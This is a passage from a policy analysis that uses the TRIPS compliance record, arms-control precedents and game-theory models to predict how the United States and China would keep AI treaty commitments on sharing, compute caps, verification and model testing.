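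A government that promised foreign laboratories supervised access to an AI model could pass the necessary law quickly and then approve requests slowly. It could also limit the number of questions a laboratory may ask, or let the developer provide a weaker version of the model. Specific requirements would help, such as a reply within thirty days and a minimum amount of computing time. Rivals would also face a problem that least developed countries did not, because the model's owner can read the questions. A Chinese laboratory that used an American model to test for military risks would reveal what worried it, as would an American laboratory using a Chinese model.

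**Safety methods.** Safety methods are the most promising category for sharing between rivals, because the giver also benefits if the recipient has fewer accidents. This may explain why testing methods were on the agenda for the American and Chinese talks in November 2026. But some methods contain sensitive information. For example, a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions, and perhaps answers, that would interest someone trying to make one. Governments would therefore probably share general techniques and redact sensitive details. They might also submit papers their researchers had already published and count them as compliance, as donors did with existing aid.

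A vague promise to spread the gains from AI would probably be poorly kept, as Article 66.2 has been. It would matter most to countries with no advanced AI industry, which might demand it in return for accepting inspections or limits on chips. Health negotiators are working on a similar exchange, in which countries would share dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. They have not finished the annex that would set its terms and now aim to do so by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026). Promising a specific amount would at least make a shortfall visible, as it did with China's promised purchases of American goods, though that shortfall went uncorrected.

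### Why rivals would hold back more, and might still trade

Rich countries did little that was new under Article 66.2, even though they had little to fear from better technology in Malawi or Niger. The United States and China would have more reason to hold back under a similar promise, because each would worry that the other might use a shared model to build weapons, break into computer networks or train a stronger model.

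Compulsory licensing would not solve this problem. A patent describes the invention, so permission to copy it has some value, but permission to use a secret model is useless without the weights. The recipient's government cannot order a foreign company to hand over the weights. The company's own government could, but governments have more practice at stopping companies from exporting technology than at forcing them to export it. If a treaty relied on privately owned models, each party would therefore need to pass a law before ratification allowing it to buy the access it has promised or require companies to provide it.

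Rivals have bargaining power that LDCs lacked. Watal and Caminero note that countries with large markets can attract technology, or even force firms to transfer it, whether or not a treaty requires it. American complaints about China's treatment of foreign investors concern the same power. In an AI treaty, each side could hold something back until the other delivered, for example by sending one set of safety tests and waiting for a comparable set before sending the next. This would work for methods that the parties can divide into small parts of similar value, but it would work badly for weights, because a single transfer gives away the whole model.

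The treaty could also require recipients to report what they received, instead of relying on the giver's report. Least developed countries would need money for staff to do this, since few could check the reports they already got. The United States and China have the staff, but either might deny receiving a useful method in order to demand another. A shared record of the date and contents of each transfer would settle whether it had taken place, though the parties could still disagree about whether it was useful.

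## How far a trade agreement can predict a safety treaty between rivals

Every prediction about AI drawn from TRIPS assumes that governments would treat promises about AI much as they treated promises about patents and counterfeits. No published study seems to test this assumption in any depth. Researchers looking for precedents for an AI treaty mostly turn to security agreements, especially nuclear ones. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report by Chinese and foreign experts, recommends WTO dispute settlement as a model for AI, but it mentions TRIPS only in a list of WTO agreements and does not discuss how well members complied with it. Applying the TRIPS record to AI is therefore an inference that depends on its premises rather than on existing research.

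### Four premises

1. TRIPS and an AI treaty both require governments to control private firms at home, at some cost, while foreigners see only part of what happens.
2. Under TRIPS, governments changed their statutes more readily than they changed how officials applied them.
3. The causes were general ones, such as weak penalties, scarce means and domestic opposition, and not something peculiar to intellectual property.
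4. Those causes would affect rivals in an AI treaty about as strongly.

If all four are true, rivals would probably pass AI laws and apply them selectively.

Premise 1 fits some commitments better than others. Under an evaluation commitment, a government would supervise companies, much as it supervises drug makers and traders under TRIPS. A compute commitment might also cover the government's own military data centres, and TRIPS offers little evidence about what governments do in secret, because the officials it covers are mostly judges, customs officers and prosecutors.

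Premise 2 has the most support, but only as a tendency. The United States lost a WTO case in 2000 over its copyright exemption for music played in bars, and has kept the exemption, while Chinese courts apparently stopped issuing anti-suit orders before any ruling. There is also little evidence on how countries apply their laws, because the main statistical studies scored the legislation itself.

Premise 3 is harder to test, since no study has separated the effects of trade pressure, lack of means and domestic interests. Nuclear safeguards, which have nothing to do with intellectual property, provide one test, and there too states behaved better where outsiders could check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under international safeguards, but no state tried to divert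 a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility that inspectors were safeguarding.

Premise 4 is the weakest, because the two cases differ on at least six points.

### Six differences

| Point | TRIPS | AI treaty between rivals | Effect on AI compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from compliance | Mainly foreign owners, who receive payments | Both sides, if the danger falls | More likely |
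| What outsiders can see | Published laws and goods on sale | Large buildings, but not the training runs inside | Less likely |
| Who detects breaches | Companies that are losing money | State agencies | Less likely, except for very large sites |
| How fast a breach pays off | A little every year | Perhaps a decisive lead within months | Less likely |
| Whether the harm can be undone | Mostly, with money or a new law | Perhaps never | More likely if both sides would suffer, less likely if only the victim would |
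| Whether the parties can punish each other | Usually only the larger one can | Both can | More likely, until one side wins |

The best reason to expect more compliance with an AI safety treaty than with TRIPS is that a country that tests its AI models protects its own people as well as others, while a country that enforces foreign patents sends money abroad. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats lower risk as the main motive for an AI treaty and a share of AI's benefits as an extra reason to sign. But this motive depends on leaders believing in the danger, and the evidence that they do is mixed. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, yet Trump was wary of new guardrails.

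A rival could read a country's AI testing law but not see whether laboratories obeyed it. *Treaty-Following AI* names unwelcome monitoring and easily exploited loopholes as major obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. It proposes designing AI agents to refuse instructions that would breach a treaty. This would build some compliance into the software, but a rival would still need to check that the agents refused such instructions.

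Copyright companies can look for piracy themselves, but no company would have the same access to a rival country's secret laboratory. Intelligence agencies have satellites and spies, but they may not share what they find. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors depend on these agencies' voluntary tips, and that an accusation based only on such tips would lack credibility. A government may also keep quiet about a breach to protect a source.

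A breach could pay off faster under an AI safety treaty than under TRIPS. Film studios lost some sales over two years of tolerated piracy, but a rival that developed AI in secret for that long could take the lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds the least to a side's chance of winning. For example, if a treaty paused training but left all the chips in place, a side that cheated could start at once. Sealing the chips in storage as well would give the other side some time to react.

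A government that violates TRIPS can repay lost royalties, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. A government has its own reason not to cheat if the likely harm is a loss of control that would hurt everyone, but permanence makes cheating more attractive if the harm is a lasting military disadvantage for its rival.

The United States and China can do each other serious damage. The threat of punishment should therefore deter some breaches of a safety treaty, provided that each side can detect them and still has something to lose when the penalty arrives.

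The importance of the shared gain from compliance depends on how much the two governments fear an uncontrolled AI, so these six points cannot simply be added up. That gain could outweigh all the difficulties of detection if both governments were greatly afraid of one, but it would matter very little if neither was.

### When each side would cheat, and when it would comply if it trusted the other

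*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate and neglect safety. Under a treaty, careful development would count as compliance and acceleration as cheating.

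The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country imposes a loss c on both, which represents the risk of accidents, misuse or war.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent. A country that cheats alone then has a 75 percent chance of getting 100 and a 25 percent chance of getting 20, which averages 80 before subtracting c. In each cell below, the first number is the result for the United States and the second is for China.

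If the danger is small (c = 10):

| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States complies** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **The United States cheats** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If the danger is large (c = 40):

| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States complies** | 60, 60 | 0, 40 |
| **The United States cheats** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

When the danger is small, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 although both could have had 60 by complying. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it describes a race. When the danger is large, a country that expects its rival to comply prefers to comply as well, because complying gives it 60 and cheating gives it 40. It would cheat only if it expected the rival to cheat, so the problem is one of trust. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag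 together but only a rabbit alone.

In general, the countries are in a race if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by cheating on a rival that complies. Here it is 0.25 × 80, or 20, so the race becomes a problem of trust once c exceeds 20.

With the same payoffs, complying is the better choice if the chance that the rival complies is greater than 20 divided by c. A government would have to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will comply if the danger, c, is 25, but only more than 20 percent sure if it is 100. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues more generally that the worse a race would be, the less perfect verification needs to be.

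In ordinary trade, the prospect of suffering next year for cheating this year helps keep a government honest. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI, by contrast, would be a one-time event that ended the game. In a version of their model with many rounds, p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With the small danger in the first table, cooperation can still hold if the careful pace earns more in each round before AGI arrives than cheating on a careful rival does, perhaps because trade continues. The extra earnings per round must exceed 10 × (1 − p)/p, which is about 1.1 if p is 90 percent but 10 if p is 50 percent, so cooperation becomes harder as AGI seems to get closer.

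Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what it takes to build the technology, their formulas give these results:

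- Both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each would stop if it trusted the other.
- Above 8.9 times, each would stop whatever the other did.

The results change if one country is ahead. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both countries make equal effort, it stops racing once a catastrophe would be about as bad as winning would be good. The country behind stops only once a catastrophe would be about 3.7 times as bad as that, so it is more likely to cheat.

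People judge the same catastrophe differently. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of doom is enough to turn the race into a problem of trust. A commenter objected that a leader might personally value winning far more, in the hope that superintelligence would cure ageing.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. It assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival might attack the project before it is finished, and losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it. Even a successful project would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home. This is a strong argument against racing for military dominance. It is weaker against a government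 that expects steady commercial and military gains from AI, because it has less to fear from each step and still does not want to fall behind.

A single AI treaty could contain some rules that countries are tempted to break and others that they mostly want to keep. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theory scenarios, matches races for greater capability to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and standard-setting to games in which everyone mainly wants to agree on something. On that view, countries would be more tempted to break a limit on computing power than a promise to use the same safety tests.

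### Why TRIPS fits neither game

In both games, each side would rather everyone complied than everyone cheated, but many TRIPS members did not have that preference. According to South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), developing countries resisted the agreement because they knew they were behind in science and technology. They could also see that today's rich countries, notably the United States, had industrialised partly by imitation under looser rules.

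Suppose that enforcing foreign patents costs a country $300 million a year, and that its own inventors earn $50 million abroad when other countries do the same. The country loses $250 million if everyone complies and nothing if nobody does, so it would not want the agreement even if it trusted the other members to comply. If the agreement also brings $400 million in textile exports, the country gains $150 million overall and has a reason to sign. But it would gain more by keeping the textile sales and not enforcing the patents.

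The United States, by contrast, would have protected most patents at home whatever India did, because its own companies wanted it to.

The whole deal, patent protection in exchange for market access, looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, since each side would like to receive without giving. But trade continues year after year, so a side that is cheated can respond, and no single breach decides the outcome.

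The TRIPS record is most useful for predicting whether governments will keep AI promises that mainly benefit others, such as giving poorer countries access to models. It is least useful for predicting whether a government will take precautions that it would want for its own safety if it could be sure its rival was taking them too.

### The case for arms control as a better guide

An AI treaty between the United States and China would involve military secrets, mutual fear and a danger to both sides. In those respects it would resemble a nuclear treaty more than a patent agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements and at least one case of actual or alleged non-compliance under each.

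| Arrangement | Verification | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International inspections | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 | UN sanctions, then a deal in 2015 that the United States left in 2018 |
| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms | Each side inspects the other | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 | The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but both sides said they would keep to the limits |
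| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspections, some at short notice | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Syria lost some of its rights as a member in 2021, while Russia shielded it in the UN Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with over 50,000 staff | Defectors revealed it from 1989 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology | None | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Other members set their own controls, since they had no procedure for expelling Russia |

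Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and the Soviet weapons programme is their clearest evidence. The Syrian case shows that detection is not enough. The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate cannot punish a serious breach and must refer it to the Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Syria. The United States and China also have vetoes, so either could block its own punishment under an AI treaty that relied on the Council.

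Baker found more encouraging results in agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each group had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems missed some serious violations. Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and other governments found out only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

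After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, governments gave them more power. Dozens of states accepted an Additional Protocol that lets the IAEA visit many more kinds of site, usually at 24 hours' notice. TRIPS members never made a comparable change, although they complained about weak enforcement for decades. The nuclear record suggests that a frightening enough failure can persuade states to accept checks they had earlier called intolerable.

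This record should be read with caution because it would not include a perfectly hidden violation, and few states have tested the strongest systems. Investigations can also be slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under the stronger rules had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Baker also expects governments to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they give AI security a lower priority.

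Defenders of the TRIPS comparison can reply that arms control covers few states and slow technologies. The treaties between Washington and Moscow do cover few states, but agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons commit all but ten states not to acquire them. The point about slow technologies is stronger. Missiles take years to develop and inspectors can count them, while a company can change or copy an AI model in far less time. Wasil and colleagues found that even the existing treaties had struggled to keep up with hypersonic weapons and synthetic biology.

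AI is also more widespread than most weapons technology. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all of it is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, which they expect to need exceptionally large data centres that satellites could find. Such projects would be harder to find if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

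Arms control is probably the better guide to how rivals would treat secret state laboratories and the largest data centres, because there are few such sites and a breach could threaten national security, while TRIPS is the better guide to duties that ministries would have to enforce against many private companies, such as routine model testing. A treaty covering both would need inspectors for the large sites and a way to judge how well each ministry enforced the rules from day to day. TRIPS members have still not found a way to do the latter.

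## What the record predicts for limits on computing power

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories. Most proposals for an AI safety treaty therefore start with a commitment to limit computing power. Foreign inspectors could check this commitment more easily than they could check a country's efforts against counterfeits, but a country could also gain much more by breaking it.

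### What two drafts would require

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers training a model above the threshold would have to accept audits of the model and of their information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

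*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much stricter. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The draft would create an international agency with the powers below. It measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its drafters describe the numbers as guesses.

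| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if the agency approves it in advance |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only at declared sites that the agency monitors |

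The draft treaty would be deep in the sense that Downs and colleagues use, because it would require governments to act very differently from how they do now. European Union law puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while the draft would ban models trained with a tenth as much.

A government that suspected a breach would ask for an explanation, due within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the government could ask the agency's fifteen-member council for an inspection. A majority could approve one, and the suspected country would then have 24 hours to open the site. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the agency's council but no veto, so none could protect an ally on its own the way Russia protected Syria. But the accused government would have to approve the inspectors, which could delay the inspection unless both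 sides had already agreed on a list.

If the council found a breach, it could demand closer monitoring, order the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft would also allow any party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop the development of superintelligence, and the other parties would agree not to treat this as aggression. The harshest penalty for breaking TRIPS, by contrast, is a loss of trade benefits. A threat to bomb a data centre might deter a small state, but few governments would believe it if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power.

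### Chips as a reward for joining

The draft treaty also uses trade linkage. Its parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, but the agency would by default refuse any sale to a country outside the treaty. Developing countries accepted TRIPS partly because refusing it would have put their place in the trading system at risk, and a country that stayed out of the draft treaty would similarly risk its supply of chips.

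The WTO offered a broader incentive than the draft treaty does. A country that protected foreign patents could sell textiles, farm products and almost anything else on better terms, while the draft offers access to the technology it restricts. A country that wanted chips for hospitals and search engines would gain a lot by joining, but there would be little benefit for one that wanted to train the world's most powerful model, which the treaty would forbid.

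Access to foreign chips also matters less to a country that makes its own. In January 2026, the United States began allowing case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Chinese customs officers were still blocking the shipments in September (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). If Beijing would rather develop its own chips than depend on American ones, a promised supply of American chips gives it little reason to sign an AI safety treaty.

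For countries that depend on imported chips, the incentive to comply could last longer than the WTO's did for China, whose trading partners had the most leverage before it joined. Chips become outdated, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of those sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A country that lost its supply would soon fall behind if others kept buying. But if the treaty stopped that growth everywhere, old chips would stay competitive and the threat of being cut off would be weaker.

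The draft is also harder to leave than the WTO. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Probably no one could make the United States or China do that.

### Counting chips and counting fakes

The United States lost part of its piracy case against China because it had no evidence of the usual scale of business in Chinese markets. Anyone with cheap equipment can copy a disc, and nobody keeps a list of the people who do.

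AI chips come from a much smaller group of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An agency with inspectors at those firms could register each new chip and follow it to a data centre.

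Researchers have already counted many of the AI chips in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI survey that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Some chips could therefore be at secret sites, but no trademark owner could count counterfeit handbags this thoroughly.

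A breach of a compute cap is harder to recognise than counterfeiting. A fake handbag on a market stall is evidence of infringement, but the same chips can run a permitted model for customers one day and train a forbidden one the next. Enforcing a cap therefore requires checking how owners use their chips as well as counting them.

### Tools for checking a compute cap

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as breaches require less computing power. Most of the eight treaty proposals they reviewed focused on chips already under monitoring.

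*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty tools by how close they were to use and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the furthest from use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that most of the methods it covered needed years of research. The table combines the three studies' findings.

| Tool | Readiness | Main limit |
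|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Needs some engineering, though customs data are already useful | Covers only the chips that someone has entered |
| On-site inspection | Ready | Takes many staff and does not provide continuous coverage |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Ready for finding large data centres | Cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Rerunning part of a declared training run | Needs research | Requires a computing site that both sides trust |
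| Meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to become widespread | No working prototype exists |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Ready | Coverage is uneven, and governments may keep what they learn secret |

Scher and Thiergart are nevertheless hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors would do better to follow chips through the supply chain than to rely on finding secret data centres.

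Giving foreign inspectors access is politically difficult, however. A meter inside a chip might one day reveal only how much calculation the chip had done, but an inspector walking through a data centre could learn much more. Until better tools exist, a government would have to admit more inspectors to make its promises credible, and its security services would have more reason to object.

### What American export controls have achieved

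The best evidence on controlling chips comes from American export rules, which show how well a government can control where chips go without the destination country's help. China never agreed to these rules, so a Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip does not put China in breach of a treaty.

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. Its policy then reversed several times. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, but after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these reversals and the rule that followed.

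The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting its chips between connected sites. It also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

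Smugglers have taken many chips to China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had arrived by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The paper makes one estimate from indictments and press reports about chips leaving lawful supply chains and another from the number and size of sellers in China, and the two overlap.

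China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is large enough to justify an investigation. An agency with a chip register could routinely make the same comparison.

American prosecutors have also brought large cases. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert AI servers, which Epoch AI values at $2.5 billion. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) reports that officers arrested the owner of a Californian company in October over servers worth more than $300 million. The allegations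 in both cases have not been proven in court.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and said that it could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

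Senators asked about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Press reports cited by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he learned in 2024 of an American investigation into the company. Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips, and stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

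A chip maker has less reason to look for breaches than a company whose products are being copied, because it has already been paid by the time a buyer passes the chips on. Prosecution and bad publicity can give it a reason to look, but a compute treaty could not rely on private companies to find breaches as much as TRIPS does.

A treaty might still work better than export controls. Selling these chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese police have no duty to stop the trade. A treaty would give them that duty. If Beijing wanted the treaty to succeed, smugglers would face police at both ends of the route. Otherwise, China might pass the required law but seldom enforce it.

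### When detection comes too late

In the inequality used for counterfeits, a government compares the yearly cost of complying with the penalty it expects. A forbidden training run may yield nothing until it ends and then yield a great deal, so it matters when other governments discover the run as well as whether they do. On the enforcement theory, a government obeys a compute cap if

(1 − p) × V + (p − s) × K < p × L + R

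V is the value of the finished model if nobody ever catches the government. K is the value it keeps if others catch it only after the run has ended. The chance that they catch and penalise it at some point is p, and the chance that they do so in time to stop the run is s. As before, L is the penalty and R is the expected loss of reputation.

The following figures are invented. V is $400 billion, p is 80 percent, L is $200 billion and R is $20 billion. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

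| Circumstances | s | K | Expected gain from cheating | Expected cost of cheating | Does the government comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detection, but others can take the model away | 10% | 0 | 80 | 180 | Yes |
| Slow detection and a permanent gain | 10% | 400 | 360 | 180 | No |
| Fast detection and a permanent gain | 60% | 400 | 160 | 180 | Yes |
| Fast detection and a permanent gain, but no penalty is possible once the run ends | 60% | 400 | 160 | 140 | No |

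The government has an 80 percent chance of being caught in each of the first three rows, but complies in only two of them. Slow detection is enough if other governments can take the model away. Otherwise, they have to discover the run before it ends.

In the last row, a government that cheats and finishes its model becomes too powerful to punish, so it faces the penalty only if it is caught before then. Deterrence therefore depends more on fast detection. If s rose to 65 percent, the expected gain from cheating would fall to $140 billion and the expected cost would rise to $150 billion, so the government would comply.

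A yearly inspection would do little to prevent a training run that takes six months. The draft treaty's 24-hour deadline for opening a suspected site would work better, although the 24 hours start only after someone has become suspicious and the council has voted.

Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how uncertain p could be. Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling has been discovered, with a central guess of 25 percent. These percentages should not be applied directly to a large state project, which might be easier or harder to find than a smuggler's shipment.

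### How efficient training weakens a fixed limit

A twenty-year patent term means the same today as it did in 1995, but a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would become less strict each year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount required halved every year (an invented rate), a dangerous model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²³ in four years, and a developer could train it without exceeding the limit.

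Negotiators could lower the threshold regularly. Some proposals discussed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* call for a review at least once a year, and two researchers it cites recommend one every couple of months. Each reduction would bring smaller and more numerous computing sites under the rules and add to the inspectors' work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips and watching declared ones to remain feasible for longer than searching for undeclared sites.

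TRIPS gives little reason to expect that a treaty can be revised quickly. Its members took fourteen years to turn the 2003 waiver on exporting medicines into a permanent amendment. The draft treaty would let the head of its agency change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would last thirty days unless a majority of the council chose to keep it. This is fast enough for the technology, but a lawful data centre could become unlawful without its government's consent. The United States, which accuses the WTO's Appellate Body of making new rules, would probably object to this power too.

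The draft would also ban research into more efficient training. Inspectors could check training runs on monitored chips for new methods, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that this would not rule out progress in secret data centres. A small team can also do some of this research through theoretical work and modest experiments, which leave far less evidence than a large training run.

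### Laws and lists first, arguments later

Predictions about compliance with a compute cap are inferences from TRIPS and from the differences between chips and patents. Rivals would most likely pass the required laws and promptly declare their commercial data centres, because both steps are visible and outsiders could compare the declarations with satellite images and sales records. Disputes would then concentrate on the sites and activities that rivals had not declared.

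The three theories of compliance lead to different expectations about those disputes.

Governments would prefer a cap on computing power that is too high to constrain them. They would obey a stricter cap where others could detect a violation before the violator benefited from it.

Many early failures to comply would be unintentional. The draft treaty would give every party 120 days to find and register all its clusters above 16 H100s, including those in universities and small companies. TRIPS gave developing countries a five-year transition, and many still missed the deadline. Poorer countries would need trained inspectors, and even rich ones would disagree about what counted as an AI chip or how to measure a training run.

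Cloud companies and chip makers would press their governments for high thresholds, just as American industry helped to defeat the worldwide licensing system in 2025. Armed forces would press for exemptions. The draft already lets the agency treat data centres differently according to their "sensitivity as relevant to national security", and a government could use those words as a security exception to keep inspectors out of the sites its rival feared most.

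Proposals already differ widely on where to set a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that would ban training above a fixed amount, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two would ban a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while the other two would allow it with a licence. All four are meant to reduce catastrophic risk, so governments with companies to protect would probably disagree even more.

Rivals would also argue over transition periods, because extra time favours whoever is behind. India's drug companies used their country's transition period, which ended in 2005, to copy medicines and build up their skills. As a hypothetical example, a treaty might freeze the leader's stock of chips at the equivalent of 10 million H100s but give its rival, which has 3 million, eighteen months before the freeze applied. If the rival doubled its stock every nine months, it would have 12 million by then.

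A country leading in AI could lose its lead during a single extension of its rival's deadline, so it would probably be less patient than rich countries were with the least developed countries and insist that both sides start on the same date. Its rival could reply that a freeze on equal terms would make the existing gap permanent. The two might have to agree on equal final limits, which the leader would reach by shutting down chips and the rival by building more.

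## What the record predicts for promises to test models

A cap on computing power limits how developers make a model, but two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do. A promise to test models deals with those abilities directly, but outsiders can learn little about how thorough the tests are from the law that implements the promise.

### One country at three levels

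A hypothetical member of an AI safety treaty has companies that release twenty models a year. The treaty requires it to test every "advanced" model before release and to block any that would seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. In the first year, its parliament passes a compliant statute that repeats the treaty's words and sets up a testing office.

The office decides that twelve of the twenty models are advanced. Its nine staff get one week with each model and see only the finished version that customers will use. All twelve pass. The government truthfully tells the other parties that it tested every model the law covers and that none failed.

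Suppose that three of the twelve models are dangerous, and that a one-week test catches a dangerous model 30 percent of the time while a thorough test catches it 90 percent of the time. If each test succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all three dangerous models pass is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, with the short test and 0.1 percent with the thorough one. A clean record is much stronger evidence of safety after thorough tests, but the government's report would read the same in both cases.

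| Level | What the government can show | What the other parties would also need |
|---|---|---|
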